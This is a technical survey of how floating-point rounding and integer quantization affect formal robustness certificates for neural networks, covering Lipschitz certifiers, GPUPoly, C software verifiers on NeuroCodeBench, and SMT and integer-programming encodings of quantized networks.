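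In float32, κ is 0.0000468 for the 784-term sums and 0.0000077 for the 128-term sums. Over the region, r starts at 10, so the hidden layer's deviation is at most 0.0000468 × 6 × 10 = 0.0028, and r becomes 20. The output error is then at most 1.5 × 0.0028 + 0.0000077 × 3 × 20, or about 0.0047. At x, where r starts at 9.7, the same calculation gives 0.0045. Together, these rounding errors raise the required margin from 0.9 to about 0.909.

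| Quantity | Float64 | Float32 | Float16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ for 784 terms | 8.7 × 10^-14 | 0.0000468 | 0.467 |
| Hidden-layer deviation over the region | 5.2 × 10^-12 | 0.0028 | 28 |
| Margin error at x | 8.4 × 10^-12 | 0.0045 | 49.9 |
| Margin error over the region | 8.7 × 10^-12 | 0.0047 | 51.4 |
| Total added to the Lipschitz term | 1.7 × 10^-11 | 0.0092 | 101 |

In float16 the condition requires a computed margin of about 102. But no hidden vector in the region is longer than 20 in real arithmetic, so no real margin can exceed 1.5 × 20 = 30. Even if rounding increased the computed margin at x by the full 49.9 that the bound allows, the result would be about 79, so this network can't get a float16 certificate for any input of this size. Certification fails because 784 roundings, each with a relative error of up to 1/2,048, could in the worst case change a product by almost half its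 value. Overflow isn't a factor, since all the sums stay below 200 and float16 goes up to 65,504.

The formula also applies to the networks with a huge hidden bias, for which the exact certifier issued false certificates. A bias of one million on each of 128 nodes is a vector of length 11.3 million, which enters r directly. With the output rows of the example, the float32 error at each of the two inputs would be about 260. At the standard radii, Murray's certifier issues no certificates for those networks.

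### Using a float64 run to tighten the bound

The worst-case bound assumes that every rounding goes in the most harmful direction. Real errors are usually much smaller, as the GPU measurements by Yao and colleagues showed. Measurements can't bound the error at untested inputs, but x is known, so the certifier can use a measurement of the error there.

Before deployment, Murray runs the network at x in float64 as well as in float32. Float64 represents every float32 weight exactly, so both runs approximate the same real-number model. The float32 deviation at x is at most the measured distance between the two hidden vectors plus the worst-case deviation of the float64 run, which is about 5 × 10^-12 in the example. If the hidden vectors were 0.000003 apart, the bound on the margin error at x would fall from 0.0045 to about 0.00045. Most of the remainder comes from the output layer, where Murray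 still uses the worst-case bound.

The float64 run can also reduce the error bound for the rest of the region, because that bound depends on r. In the example, the worst-case r for the hidden layer is 20. If the float64 hidden vector at x has length 5, moving the input by 0.3 can change the exact hidden vector by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so r can be lowered to 5.6 plus the float64 run's tiny error. The gain is larger in deep networks, where the worst-case r is computed by multiplying the norms of all the earlier layers.

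### What the guarantee costs

Murray measured the loss in certified inputs on six fully connected networks. Three are the image classifiers that Tobler and colleagues trained. A fourth classifies particle-physics data from the HIGGS dataset, and the other two recognise handwritten characters from EMNIST, with 62 classes in the ByClass version and 47 in the Balanced version. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each check certifies.

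| Network | Radius | Real arithmetic | Float32, worst-case bound | Float32, with float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS, 1,024 nodes per layer | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST ByClass | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST Balanced | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

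In float64, the sound check certifies exactly the same inputs as the real-number check on all of these networks. In float16, it certifies no inputs, with or without the measurements. The certifier does not run if any layer has n·u ≥ 1, which rules out CIFAR-10 in float16, where a layer with 3,072 inputs has n·u = 1.5.

At float32, accounting for rounding error removes few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where it removes more than half. The difference comes from the length of the input relative to the radius ε, not from the network's size, since EMNIST ByClass uses the same hidden layers and loses only 1.16 percentage points. Rounding error grows with the size of the values in the network, while the Lipschitz term grows with ε. A typical CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as long as the radius, against 35 times for EMNIST ByClass. On average, the rounding term is slightly larger than the Lipschitz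 term for CIFAR-10 and only 8% of it for EMNIST ByClass.

Even before accounting for rounding, the CIFAR-10 check leaves about a fifth of the test images undecided. The real-number check certifies 46.12% of them, and attacks showed that at least 33.4% are not robust. Murray takes this as a sign that the global Lipschitz constant is loose for that network. The float64 measurements recover just over half of the certificates lost to rounding.

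Wider layers also increase the loss, because γₙ grows with n. On networks for the HIGGS data, increasing the width from 128 to 1,024 nodes per layer raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points on a sample of 10,000 test inputs. Using the measurements reduced it to 1.4 points or less at every width.

On a laptop CPU, certifying one input takes 2 to 8 milliseconds with the worst-case bound and 5 to 16 milliseconds with the measurements. Computing the matrix norms beforehand takes up to about three minutes per network.

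### Verifiers that allow for rounding in each operation

Other verifiers allow for rounding error at every step of the analysis. The *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)*, from the SRI Lab at ETH Zurich, is a collection of such tools that includes DeepZ and DeepPoly.

DeepPoly gives each node an interval and lower and upper bounds that are linear expressions in the previous layer's nodes. To compute a numerical bound, it substitutes these expressions into one another until only the inputs remain. In the small network from the beginning, with x between 0.6 and 1.4, the node for class A is always on and equals 2x − 1. The node for class B switches on at x = 1, and the line 0.5x − 0.3 lies on or above it throughout the region. The margin is therefore at least (2x − 1) − (0.5x − 0.3) = 1.5x − 0.7, which is smallest at x = 0.6, where it equals 0.2. Bounding the two scores separately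 gave a lower bound of −0.2, which is too weak to prove robustness. DeepPoly can prove it because it expresses the bounds on both scores in terms of the same x.

DeepZ tracks such dependencies differently, by representing each node's value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1, so that unknowns common to two nodes can cancel when the margin is computed.

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly. It replaces the coefficients in the linear expressions with intervals and rounds them outward to account for rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic. It also moves each term of a sum outward to the next representable number, which is meant to account for rounding in the network. Handling rounding this way doubles memory use and more than doubles the number of floating-point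 operations. GPUPoly still verified a residual network with about a million neurons in 34.5 milliseconds and was at least 190 times as fast as DeepPoly on a CPU.

*Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang et al., 2024) presents FMIPVerify, which uses mixed-integer programming. Mixed-integer solvers work with real variables and cannot represent rounding directly, so FMIPVerify encloses the floating-point computation in intervals of real numbers. According to Murray, the experiments used MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

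### Is ERAN sound for deployed networks?

ETH Zurich's SRI Lab describes ERAN as sound under floating-point arithmetic, except for the external solver that RefineZono and RefinePoly call. Murray accepts this and lists DeepZ and DeepPoly among the verifiers that are sound for floating-point execution. Szász and colleagues say that no verifier they know of is sound for deployed networks, and DeepZ and DeepPoly both failed some of their tests.

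Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify the computation. Nobody denies that the two tools are sound for the real-number model. There is also a good argument that they are sound when the network uses the verifier's number format and order of addition, because Murray applies to GPUPoly the same reasoning about outward rounding that Szász and colleagues use in their proof for interval arithmetic.

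Müller and colleagues state that GPUPoly covers every order of execution, and Murray assumes this without proof. The rule they describe does not cover every order, as the earlier sum of 2^53 and nine 1s shows. If the verifier adds the 1s first, moving each term outward by one step reduces the lower bound only to 2^53 + 6, so the interval still excludes the 2^53 that a machine can return by adding in another order.

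Szász and colleagues are right on this point. Moving each term by one step allows for one rounding, but a term can go through as many as n roundings. Widening each product by γₙ times its size would cover the sum in any order, but would loosen the bounds. In an ordinary network, the rounding error that GPUPoly misses is probably much smaller than the looseness of its other bounds, but it becomes a serious problem if an untrusted supplier chooses the weights.

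The number format is a more immediate concern for users. GPUPoly covers network executions in the same precision that GPUPoly itself runs in, and Murray found that ERAN's standard interface always passes it float64 data. A certificate obtained through that interface therefore applies to float64 execution, while most networks run in float32. Murray had to modify the interface to get GPUPoly's float32 analysis.

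In slides from February 2026, Szász reports that the group at Szeged has implemented two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, which take the order of addition into account and correctly bound the networks with hidden precision and order detectors. He describes a paper as in preparation. It does not appear to have been published as of early December 2026, so there are no public figures for how tight the bounds are or how long they take to compute.

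### GPUPoly and the Lipschitz method compared

Murray ran both methods on the five image networks. GPUPoly's float32 analysis performs poorly on them, partly because the verifier also calculates in float32 and its outward rounding accumulates during the substitutions. To separate the effect of the verifier's rounding from that of the network's, Murray built a more generous version that calculates in float64 but widens each product by the float32 rounding error. This version barely allows for the rounding of float32 additions, so it is not sound for float32, and its results are better than a sound version would achieve.

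The table shows the percentage of test images that are both certified and correctly classified. The float32 column for the Lipschitz method includes the float64 measurements.

| Network | Lipschitz, real arithmetic | Lipschitz, float32 | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, generous float32 | GPUPoly, own float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
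| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST ByClass | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST Balanced | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

GPUPoly limits the change in each pixel separately, whereas the Lipschitz method limits the Euclidean distance. Murray divided each Euclidean radius by the square root of the number of inputs, so 0.3 became 0.0107 for a 784-pixel image. GPUPoly's region then fits inside the Euclidean one, so GPUPoly has less to prove. But these networks were trained to pass a Lipschitz check, which favours Murray's certifier. The absolute percentages are therefore a poor guide to which method is better in general.

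Comparing each method with its own result in real arithmetic is fairer. At float32, the Lipschitz method keeps at least 98.3% of its certified and correct images on four networks, and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. The generous GPUPoly keeps 99.6% on MNIST but between 1.3% and 70% on the other networks. Murray attributes the difference to where each method allows for rounding. The Lipschitz method subtracts from the margin a single error term, which grows from layer to layer with the matrix norms. GPUPoly widens every product, and the widening spreads through the same chain of substitutions that makes its real-number bounds precise. On CIFAR-10, the widening more than cancels GPUPoly's advantage in precision.

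In float64 neither method loses any certificates to rounding, and in float16 neither certifies anything. The Lipschitz method was also 11 to 26 times as fast, even though it ran on a laptop and GPUPoly ran on a data-centre GPU. The Lipschitz method's time includes the float64 measurements and a share of the time for computing the norms. But GPUPoly handles convolutional and residual networks, while Murray's program accepts only fully connected ones.

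### Executions that the bound does not cover

The guarantee applies to executions that follow the one-operation rule. Software that replaces subnormal results with zero, as TensorFlow does in float32, slightly violates this rule. Murray gives larger constants that cover both kinds of execution, although the machine-checked proof doesn't include them. The added error is negligible in float32, where replacing a subnormal result with zero changes it by at most about 10^-38.

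Activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh are a bigger gap, because the recurrence leaves out the rounding involved in computing them. The same is true of batch normalization that has not been folded into the weights, and of residual connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later one. Murray expects each to need one more term in an existing bound, and cites published error analyses that show how to treat activations.

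Fused kernels and specialised hardware are harder to generalise about. A single fused multiply-add removes a rounding, so the count of at most n factors per product still holds. But the group addition on tensor cores doesn't follow the one-operation rule, and other fused kernels may rearrange the calculation in ways that need separate analysis. Murray leaves all of these to future work.

Wide accumulators are the most promising of the missing cases. The float16 results above assume that the machine rounds every intermediate sum to float16, but accelerators commonly multiply float16 numbers and add the products in float32. In the worked example, if the machine adds in float32 by the standard rules and rounds only each node's final value to float16, the worst-case change to a product in the hidden layer falls from 47% to about 0.05%. The total rounding term falls from 101 to about 0.15, and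 the required margin would be about 1.05, which many inputs could meet. A certifier would still need an error model for how the particular chip adds.

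## Checking the network's code with software verifiers

Murray's error bounds are pessimistic and leave out the rounding inside activation functions such as the sigmoid. A software verifier can avoid both limitations because it analyses a program's own sequence of operations under the machine's floating-point rules. *An Efficient Floating-Point Bit-Blasting API for Verifying C Programs* (Gadelha, Cordeiro and Nicole, 2020) mentions one such tool, Astrée, which engineers have applied outside machine learning, to Airbus flight control software.

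Using such a tool requires first converting the network to C. Manino and colleagues did this with onnx2c and keras2c, which produce plain C for microcontrollers. They added a short main program that leaves the inputs unspecified, restricts them to a region, and calls an error function if the output violates the property. The verifier then has to determine whether any permitted input leads to that call.

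### From floating-point operations to bits

Two of the verifiers they tested, CBMC and ESBMC, are bounded model checkers. A bounded model checker unrolls the program's loops up to some number of repetitions and translates the resulting operations into one large logical formula about individual bits. The formula is true exactly when the input is permitted and the property fails. If a solver finds bit values that make the formula true, they form a counterexample. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the property holds for every execution that stays within the unrolled repetitions. The loops of a feed-forward network have fixed lengths, so the checker can unroll them completely and prove the property for every permitted input.

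Gadelha and colleagues describe four stages for each floating-point operation. In a toy format with four-bit significands, the product 1.625 × 1.375 goes through them as follows:

1. Unpack the numbers into sign, exponent and significand. The significands are 1.101 and 1.011 in binary, and both exponents are 0.
2. Multiply the significands in a result twice as long, and add the exponents. This gives 10.001111, or 2.234375.
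3. Round to four significant bits. The kept part is 1.000 with exponent 1, and the dropped bits amount to more than half a unit, so the result becomes 1.001.
4. Pack the parts together again. The result is 2.25.

The verifier treats the digits as unknowns and represents each stage as a circuit of logic gates. The multiplication in the second stage needs a large circuit because it multiplies every bit of one significand by every bit of the other, then adds all the products. Four-bit significands need 16 one-bit products, float32 needs 24 × 24 = 576, and float64 needs 2,809. A floating-point addition only aligns two significands and adds them once.

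A layer with 784 inputs and 128 nodes has 100,352 multiplications, which become nearly 58 million one-bit products in float32. The weights are constants, so the verifier can drop the products with their zero bits, but that removes only about half. *An efficient constraint based framework for handling floating point SMT problems* (2020) describes the same explosion in formula size with more operations and wider numbers.

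The verifier must also translate the code's arithmetic correctly. ESBMC originally represented C's floating-point numbers in fixed point, with a set number of binary digits after the point, and so accepted the claim that 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3. In float64 the two sides differ in the last digit. In *Building Better Bit-Blasting for Floating-Point Problems*, Brain, Schanda and Sun call the encodings of floating-point operations complex and error-prone, and offer a library of encodings that solvers can share.

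### An activation function that decreases

SoftSign(x) = x/(|x| + 1) is a cheap substitute for the sigmoid. Over the reals it never decreases. Manino and colleagues show that its float32 version does, with the inputs 15 and 15.00000286. These are three float32 steps apart, and working through the numbers in between shows what happens:

| Input x | Float32 value of \|x\| + 1 | Float32 SoftSign |
|---|---|---|
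| 15 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000095 | 16 | 0.93750006 |
| 15.00000191 | 16.00000191 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.93749994 |

The gap between float32 numbers doubles at 16, so adding 1 can lose the last bit of the input. In the bottom row, the exact sum lies halfway between 16.00000191 and 16.00000381, and the tie rule rounds it up. Dividing by the rounded sum then gives a result that is slightly too small.

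The drop is only one float32 step, but it invalidates the common shortcut of bounding a non-decreasing function on an interval by evaluating it at the two ends. The calculation at 15 involves no rounding, so the lower bound is 0.9375 even with outward rounding. The running network computes 0.93749994, which is below that bound. A software verifier doesn't need the shortcut because it analyzes the addition and division directly.

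### A benchmark with known answers

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to find out how well software verifiers handle such code. It contains 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with about 170,000 parameters. Of these programs, 450 satisfy their property and 462 violate it.

For functions of one input, the researchers established the answers by trying every float32 value. For many of the networks, they built the answer in, for example by encoding a logical formula they had made satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Another 331 programs come from the neural network verification competition. The researchers reran the competition's known counterexamples in C and dropped two properties whose counterexamples no longer worked. For the 125 competition properties listed as true, they had to trust verifiers that use real arithmetic, so some of these answers could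 be wrong for the C code.

They ran eight verifiers, using the versions and settings that the tools' developers had submitted to the 2024 Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). Each program got 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory. All the researchers help develop ESBMC, but they say they did not change it for the study.

| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No verdict |
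|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so 22% of their definite verdicts were wrong.

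Most of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, which a user can expose by running the program on the reported input. CBMC and ESBMC supply complete counterexamples for this, but Pinaka does not. PeSCo's errors are more dangerous because it declared 34 properties proved, and 10 of them were false. Nearly all the wrong verdicts came within the first few seconds, so very quick answers are worth checking.

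### How large a network the tools can handle

| Category | Programs | Correct, average of eight tools | Wrong, average | Correct, ESBMC | Correct, CBMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% | 72 | 69 |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% | 27 | 23 |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% | 25 | 22 |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 108 | 9.8% | 0% | 16 | 55 |
| ReLU networks encoding logical formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 16 | 41 |
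| Networks approximating a polynomial | 96 | 6.6% | 0% | 6 | 45 |
| Hopfield networks, which restore corrupted patterns | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% | 0 | 36 |
| Controllers from reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 0% | 0 | 80 |
| Probability-density networks | 35 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The single layers have only 2 to 10 entries. ESBMC solved 84% of them, but only about 5% (38 of 711) of the programs that contain a whole network. Among the Lipschitz-bounded networks, it proved properties only for those with four nodes per layer, which have fewer than 80 parameters by the researchers' formula. For wider networks, it found some counterexamples but no proofs. It solved every logical-formula network with five input variables, the largest of which has 322 parameters.

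The controllers are the most realistic test. They perform tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and docking a spacecraft, and have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 nodes. Only CBMC returned any verdicts on them, although specialised verifiers for the real-number model routinely handle networks of this size.

### Code for the mathematical functions

Many activation functions call C's mathematical library, for example to compute the exponential. The C99 standard leaves the accuracy of these library functions, and even of addition and multiplication, to the implementation. A verifier given only the network's code therefore can't determine what a library call returns.

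2LS gives up when it finds such a call, and CPAChecker usually reports an error. CBMC lets most calls return any number, sometimes within a plausible range such as −1 to 1 for the cosine. This is safe for proofs, because a property that holds for every return value also holds for the real one. But it causes false alarms, because two calls can return unrelated values. For example, if cos(x) returned 0.3 and cos(−x) returned 0.7, the verifier would report that the cosine is not symmetric.

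Manino and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with explicit C code for the mathematical functions, taken from MUSL, a standard library whose functions are not always correctly rounded, and from CORE-MATH, a library of correctly rounded functions. The table counts verdicts over all 912 programs, 180 of which call the mathematical library.

| Verifier | No library code, correct / wrong | MUSL, correct / wrong | CORE-MATH, correct / wrong |
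|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 / 121 | 354 / 25 | 375 / 69 |
| ESBMC | 162 / 0 | 147 / 3 | 131 / 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 / 82 | 123 / 5 | 112 / 24 |
| PeSCo | 49 / 10 | 46 / 45 | 48 / 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 / 0 | 46 / 17 | 39 / 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 / 12 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 2LS | 14 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The researchers call the improvements minor, which is fair for the number of correct verdicts. The extra library code gives a verifier more to analyse, and some tools could not process it at all. For CBMC and Pinaka, however, MUSL removed most of the false alarms, which makes their remaining verdicts much more useful. It could not fix 24 of CBMC's original false alarms, because they concerned ReLU networks that call none of its functions.

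### Changes from one version to the next

The researchers also ran nine yearly versions of ESBMC on the benchmark. Six of them show the pattern:

| ESBMC version | Correct | Wrong | False proofs among the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 83 | 10 |
| 2022 | 421 | 315 | 234 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 | 210 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

The versions from 2022 and 2023 had a bug in k-induction, a technique for proving properties of loops without unrolling them completely, and declared hundreds of false properties proved. Nobody noticed the bug until the first version of the benchmark appeared. Yet these versions look the strongest if one counts only correct verdicts. Any record of a software verification result should therefore include the verifier's version number, and a newer version isn't necessarily better.

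That first version, *NeuroCodeBench* (2023), found that the leading verifiers could not give correct verdicts on most of its properties. SV-COMP added it to the 2024 competition, and developers could try the programs beforehand and repair their tools. Wrong verdicts fell sharply, and some developers told the researchers informally that the benchmark had prompted their repairs. NeuroCodeBench 2.0 joined the 2026 competition and had a smaller effect.

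The official SV-COMP (2026) results group the network programs with other numerical code in a category of 1,400 floating-point tasks, so the category's scores do not show how any tool did on the networks alone. ESBMC's entry scored highest, with 1,009 of 2,371 possible points. CBMC and Pinaka, which ran without active support from their teams, scored −785 and −351 because the competition deducts points for wrong verdicts.

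The competition offers little protection against false proofs in the floating-point category beyond comparing verdicts with the known answers. In other categories, a verifier that declares a program correct has to supply evidence that a second tool can check. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) lists the floating-point category among those that support checkable evidence only for violations.

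### When this route makes sense

Software verification is worth trying for an activation function, a single small layer, or a controller with at most a few hundred parameters. It covers the actual order of addition, the rounding inside activation functions, and overflow to infinity. The tools can also check the C code for errors such as reading past the end of an array, which a proof about the mathematical function does not cover.

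For a function of one float32 input, a simpler method is to try all of the format's roughly 4.3 billion values, as Manino and colleagues did to establish their answers. Checking that a function never decreases takes one pass that compares each output with the next. If the test runs compiled code on the target device, it also covers the compiler and the library. Two independent float32 inputs have about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations, which is too many to test in practice.

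A proof about C source code holds on the device only if the compiler preserves the code's arithmetic. Besides fusing operations, a compiler may keep intermediate results in a wider format, or reorder sums if the user has switched on aggressive optimisation. The user should disable these options or verify code that reflects them. The proof can also fail to hold if the verifier and the processor use different number formats. Gadelha and colleagues explain that their encoding uses 128 bits for C's "long double" type, while some processors use 80 bits and so round differently.

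The C program also has to be the one that runs, and the C code that onnx2c generates is not the program that PyTorch runs on a GPU. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that one could in principle verify the low-level code of every library involved, but existing tools struggle with its scale and complexity.

The user again has to choose between one implementation of the mathematical library and a class of them. A proof that uses MUSL's source code applies only to a device that runs the same functions. Letting the exponential return any value within a stated error makes the proof apply to every library that meets that limit.

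## Verifying integer-quantized networks exactly

Integer arithmetic removes several details that complicate proofs about floating-point code. A quantized ReLU network calls no mathematical library, and its sums are the same in any order as long as they don't overflow. But quantization causes much larger errors than float32, so a verification result for the real-number model is unreliable for the quantized network. Researchers have therefore encoded the integer calculation itself, including every shift and clamp, for general-purpose solvers. If the encoding matches the device's arithmetic and the solver's result is correct, the proof holds for the deployed network.

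### More bits do not guarantee a safer network

In real arithmetic, a neuron that computes ReLU(0.3a + 0.3b − 0.55) outputs 0.05 at a = b = 1. The table shows the same neuron with its parameters rounded to a given number of binary digits after the point.

| Fractional bits | 0.3 becomes | 0.55 becomes | Output at a = b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
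| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |

The property that this output is positive holds in real arithmetic and with 1 or 4 fractional bits, but fails with 2 or 3. The property that the output is at most 0.06 holds in real arithmetic and with 2 or 3 bits, but fails with 1 or 4. An extra bit halves the maximum rounding error in a parameter, but it can also reverse the direction of the total error, which may move the output across a threshold.

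Rounding between layers has the same effect even when every weight is exact. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, give an example in which one path through a small network halves the input, subtracts the result from 1, and multiplies by 1.5. For an input of 1.5, the real values are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.375. Three fractional bits represent all of these exactly. With two bits, truncation reduces the final output to 0.25. With one bit, truncation reduces 0.75 to 0.5, so the subtraction gives 0.5 and the multiplication gives 0.75, which is then truncated to 0.5. If the decision boundary is at 0.3, only the two-bit network classifies the input differently from the real-valued network.

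They found the same behaviour in a trained MNIST digit classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 nodes, and 10 outputs. They trained it in floating point and then rounded it to between 6 and 10 bits. Each pixel could change by one or two of its 256 grey levels. They compared exact verdicts on the quantized networks with Reluplex's verdicts on the real-number model, for the 244 test images on which every method finished.

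| Bits | Correct on the unchanged image | Correct and robust | Only the real-number model robust | Only the quantized network robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Most of the 25% at 6 bits seems to reflect lost accuracy rather than successful attacks, because the 6-bit network already misclassified more than a quarter of the images before any pixel changed. The last two rows are better evidence that the verdicts differ, because those networks were about as accurate as the original, but 0.4% is a single image. Some images were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10 bits.

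Ordinary attacks could not reliably replace verification. A gradient attack designed for quantized networks missed about a tenth of the vulnerable images at 7 bits, although it missed none at 10 bits.

### Describing the arithmetic bit by bit

Giacobbe and colleagues used an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula. Here the variables are bit-vectors, which are strings of bits with a fixed length. As an example, take a neuron with two fractional bits, stored weights 7 and −3, stored inputs 5 and 4, and a stored bias of 2. The formula describes four steps:

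1. Multiply each weight by its input, which gives 35 and −12. The product of two B-bit numbers needs up to 2B bits.
2. Add the products, which gives 23. A sum of k products needs about log₂ k extra bits to rule out overflow.
3. Shift the sum right by two bits. This divides it by 4 and drops the fraction, so 5.75 becomes 5.
4. Add the bias to get 7, and clamp the result between 0 and an upper limit. The formula expresses the clamp as two if-then-else choices. The value 7 is within the limits and stands for 1.75.

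The full formula links these steps for every neuron. As in bounded model checking, it also restricts the input to the region and requires the output to violate the property, so any solution is a counterexample.

The arrangement of the sums greatly affected speed. A device typically adds products one at a time to a running total, and copying that order produces a long chain of additions. Giacobbe and colleagues instead arranged each sum as a balanced tree, which leaves an integer sum unchanged. With a limit of 16 hours per image, the solver Boolector needed a median of 3 hours 25 minutes for the 6-bit network with the chain, and solved no images at higher precision. With the tree, the median was 18 minutes at 6 bits and roughly doubled with each extra bit on average, reaching almost nine hours at 10 bits. Three other solvers failed even at 6 bits.

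The method also works for properties that compare two runs of a network. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores, then encoded two copies of it whose inputs could differ only in the student's gender. The two predictions could differ by at most 15 points when the network was quantized to 9 or 10 bits, but by up to 22 points at 6 bits, although the average test error hardly changed.

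Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, tried to close the gap in scale between this method and real-number verifiers. They also proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard for bit-vector specifications, so part of the gap comes from the problem itself. Their encoding starts by bounding every neuron with interval arithmetic and makes three simplifications:

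- If a neuron's interval rules out one branch of a clamp, the encoding omits that branch.
- Each variable gets only as many bits as its interval requires.
- The encoding reuses products. If it already contains 3x, for instance, it obtains 6x by shifting 3x one place to the left.

They tested a 6-bit MNIST network with 52,650 parameters. The original method used an older SAT solver (the component that searches the final formula about single bits), so they also ran it with the newer solver from their own version.

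| Change per pixel, in grey levels | Images | Solved by the 2020 encoding | With the newer SAT solver | With the simplifications as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |

The median time for a solved image fell from 8,803 seconds to 2,798 with the newer SAT solver, and to 5 with the simplifications. Removing branches accounted for nearly all of the improvement from the simplifications. The number of solved images fell from 318 to 88 without branch removal, but only to 315 without the reduced bit lengths and 316 without the reuse of products. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that the last two simplifications interfere with the quick searches Boolector tries first.

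*Neural Model Checking* (2024) reports that negative numbers considerably slowed the bit-vector solver Bitwuzla. The paper's encoding therefore rearranges each sum so that all the multiplications use non-negative numbers and a single subtraction accounts for the signs.

QNNVerifier, a tool from 2021, treats the problem as software verification. It analyses a fixed-point implementation of the network with a model checker, and replaces activation functions such as the sigmoid with tables of values. The tables let it handle activations that the integer-programming encodings below cannot express. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) also studies this approach, including how the number of bits affects the verdict and the running time, and lists remaining obstacles for large networks.

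### One rounding step as two inequalities

Integer programming looks for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. A mixed-integer program also has variables that can take fractional values. The weighted sums in a quantized network are already linear, but solvers for these programs have no operation for shifting bits or dropping a fraction. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas, 2022) expresses this step with two inequalities.

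Let t be an integer total that the machine shifts right by F bits, and let y be the integer result. The exact quotient is t/2^F, and y has to be this number rounded down. The constraints are

t/2^F − c ≤ y ≤ t/2^F, where 1 − 2^-F ≤ c < 1.

The right-hand inequality prevents y from being too large, and the left-hand one prevents it from being too small, because c is less than 1. The constant c must still be large enough to permit the correct answer. The fractional part of t/2^F is a multiple of 2^-F, so it is at most 1 − 2^-F.

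For t = 55 and F = 2, the quotient is 13.75. With c = 0.75, the constraints become 13 ≤ y ≤ 13.75, so y must be 13. Adding one half to both bounds rounds the quotient to the nearest integer instead, with ties rounded up. The range is then 13.5 to 14.25, so y must be 14.

A clamp needs a yes-or-no variable to choose between its branches. A common technique adds a very large constant M, multiplied by that variable, to each inequality of the branch that does not apply, so that the inequality holds whatever the other values are.

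Mistry and colleagues tested this encoding with the solver Gurobi, mostly on networks with 8-bit numbers, and compared it with an earlier bit-vector encoding by Baranowski and colleagues. The times below are averages over solved queries, with Gurobi using eight threads.

| Network | Queries | Solved by integer programming | Average time | Solved by bit-vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, hidden layers of 16 and 16 | 100 | 100 | 6 s | 0 |
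| MNIST, ten hidden layers of 10 | 100 | 100 | 129 s | 0 |
| MNIST, hidden layers of 256 and 256 | 100 | 100 | 162 s | 0 |
| Vehicle collision prediction | 500 | 500 | 1.6 s | 500 |
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 160 | 17 s | 175 |

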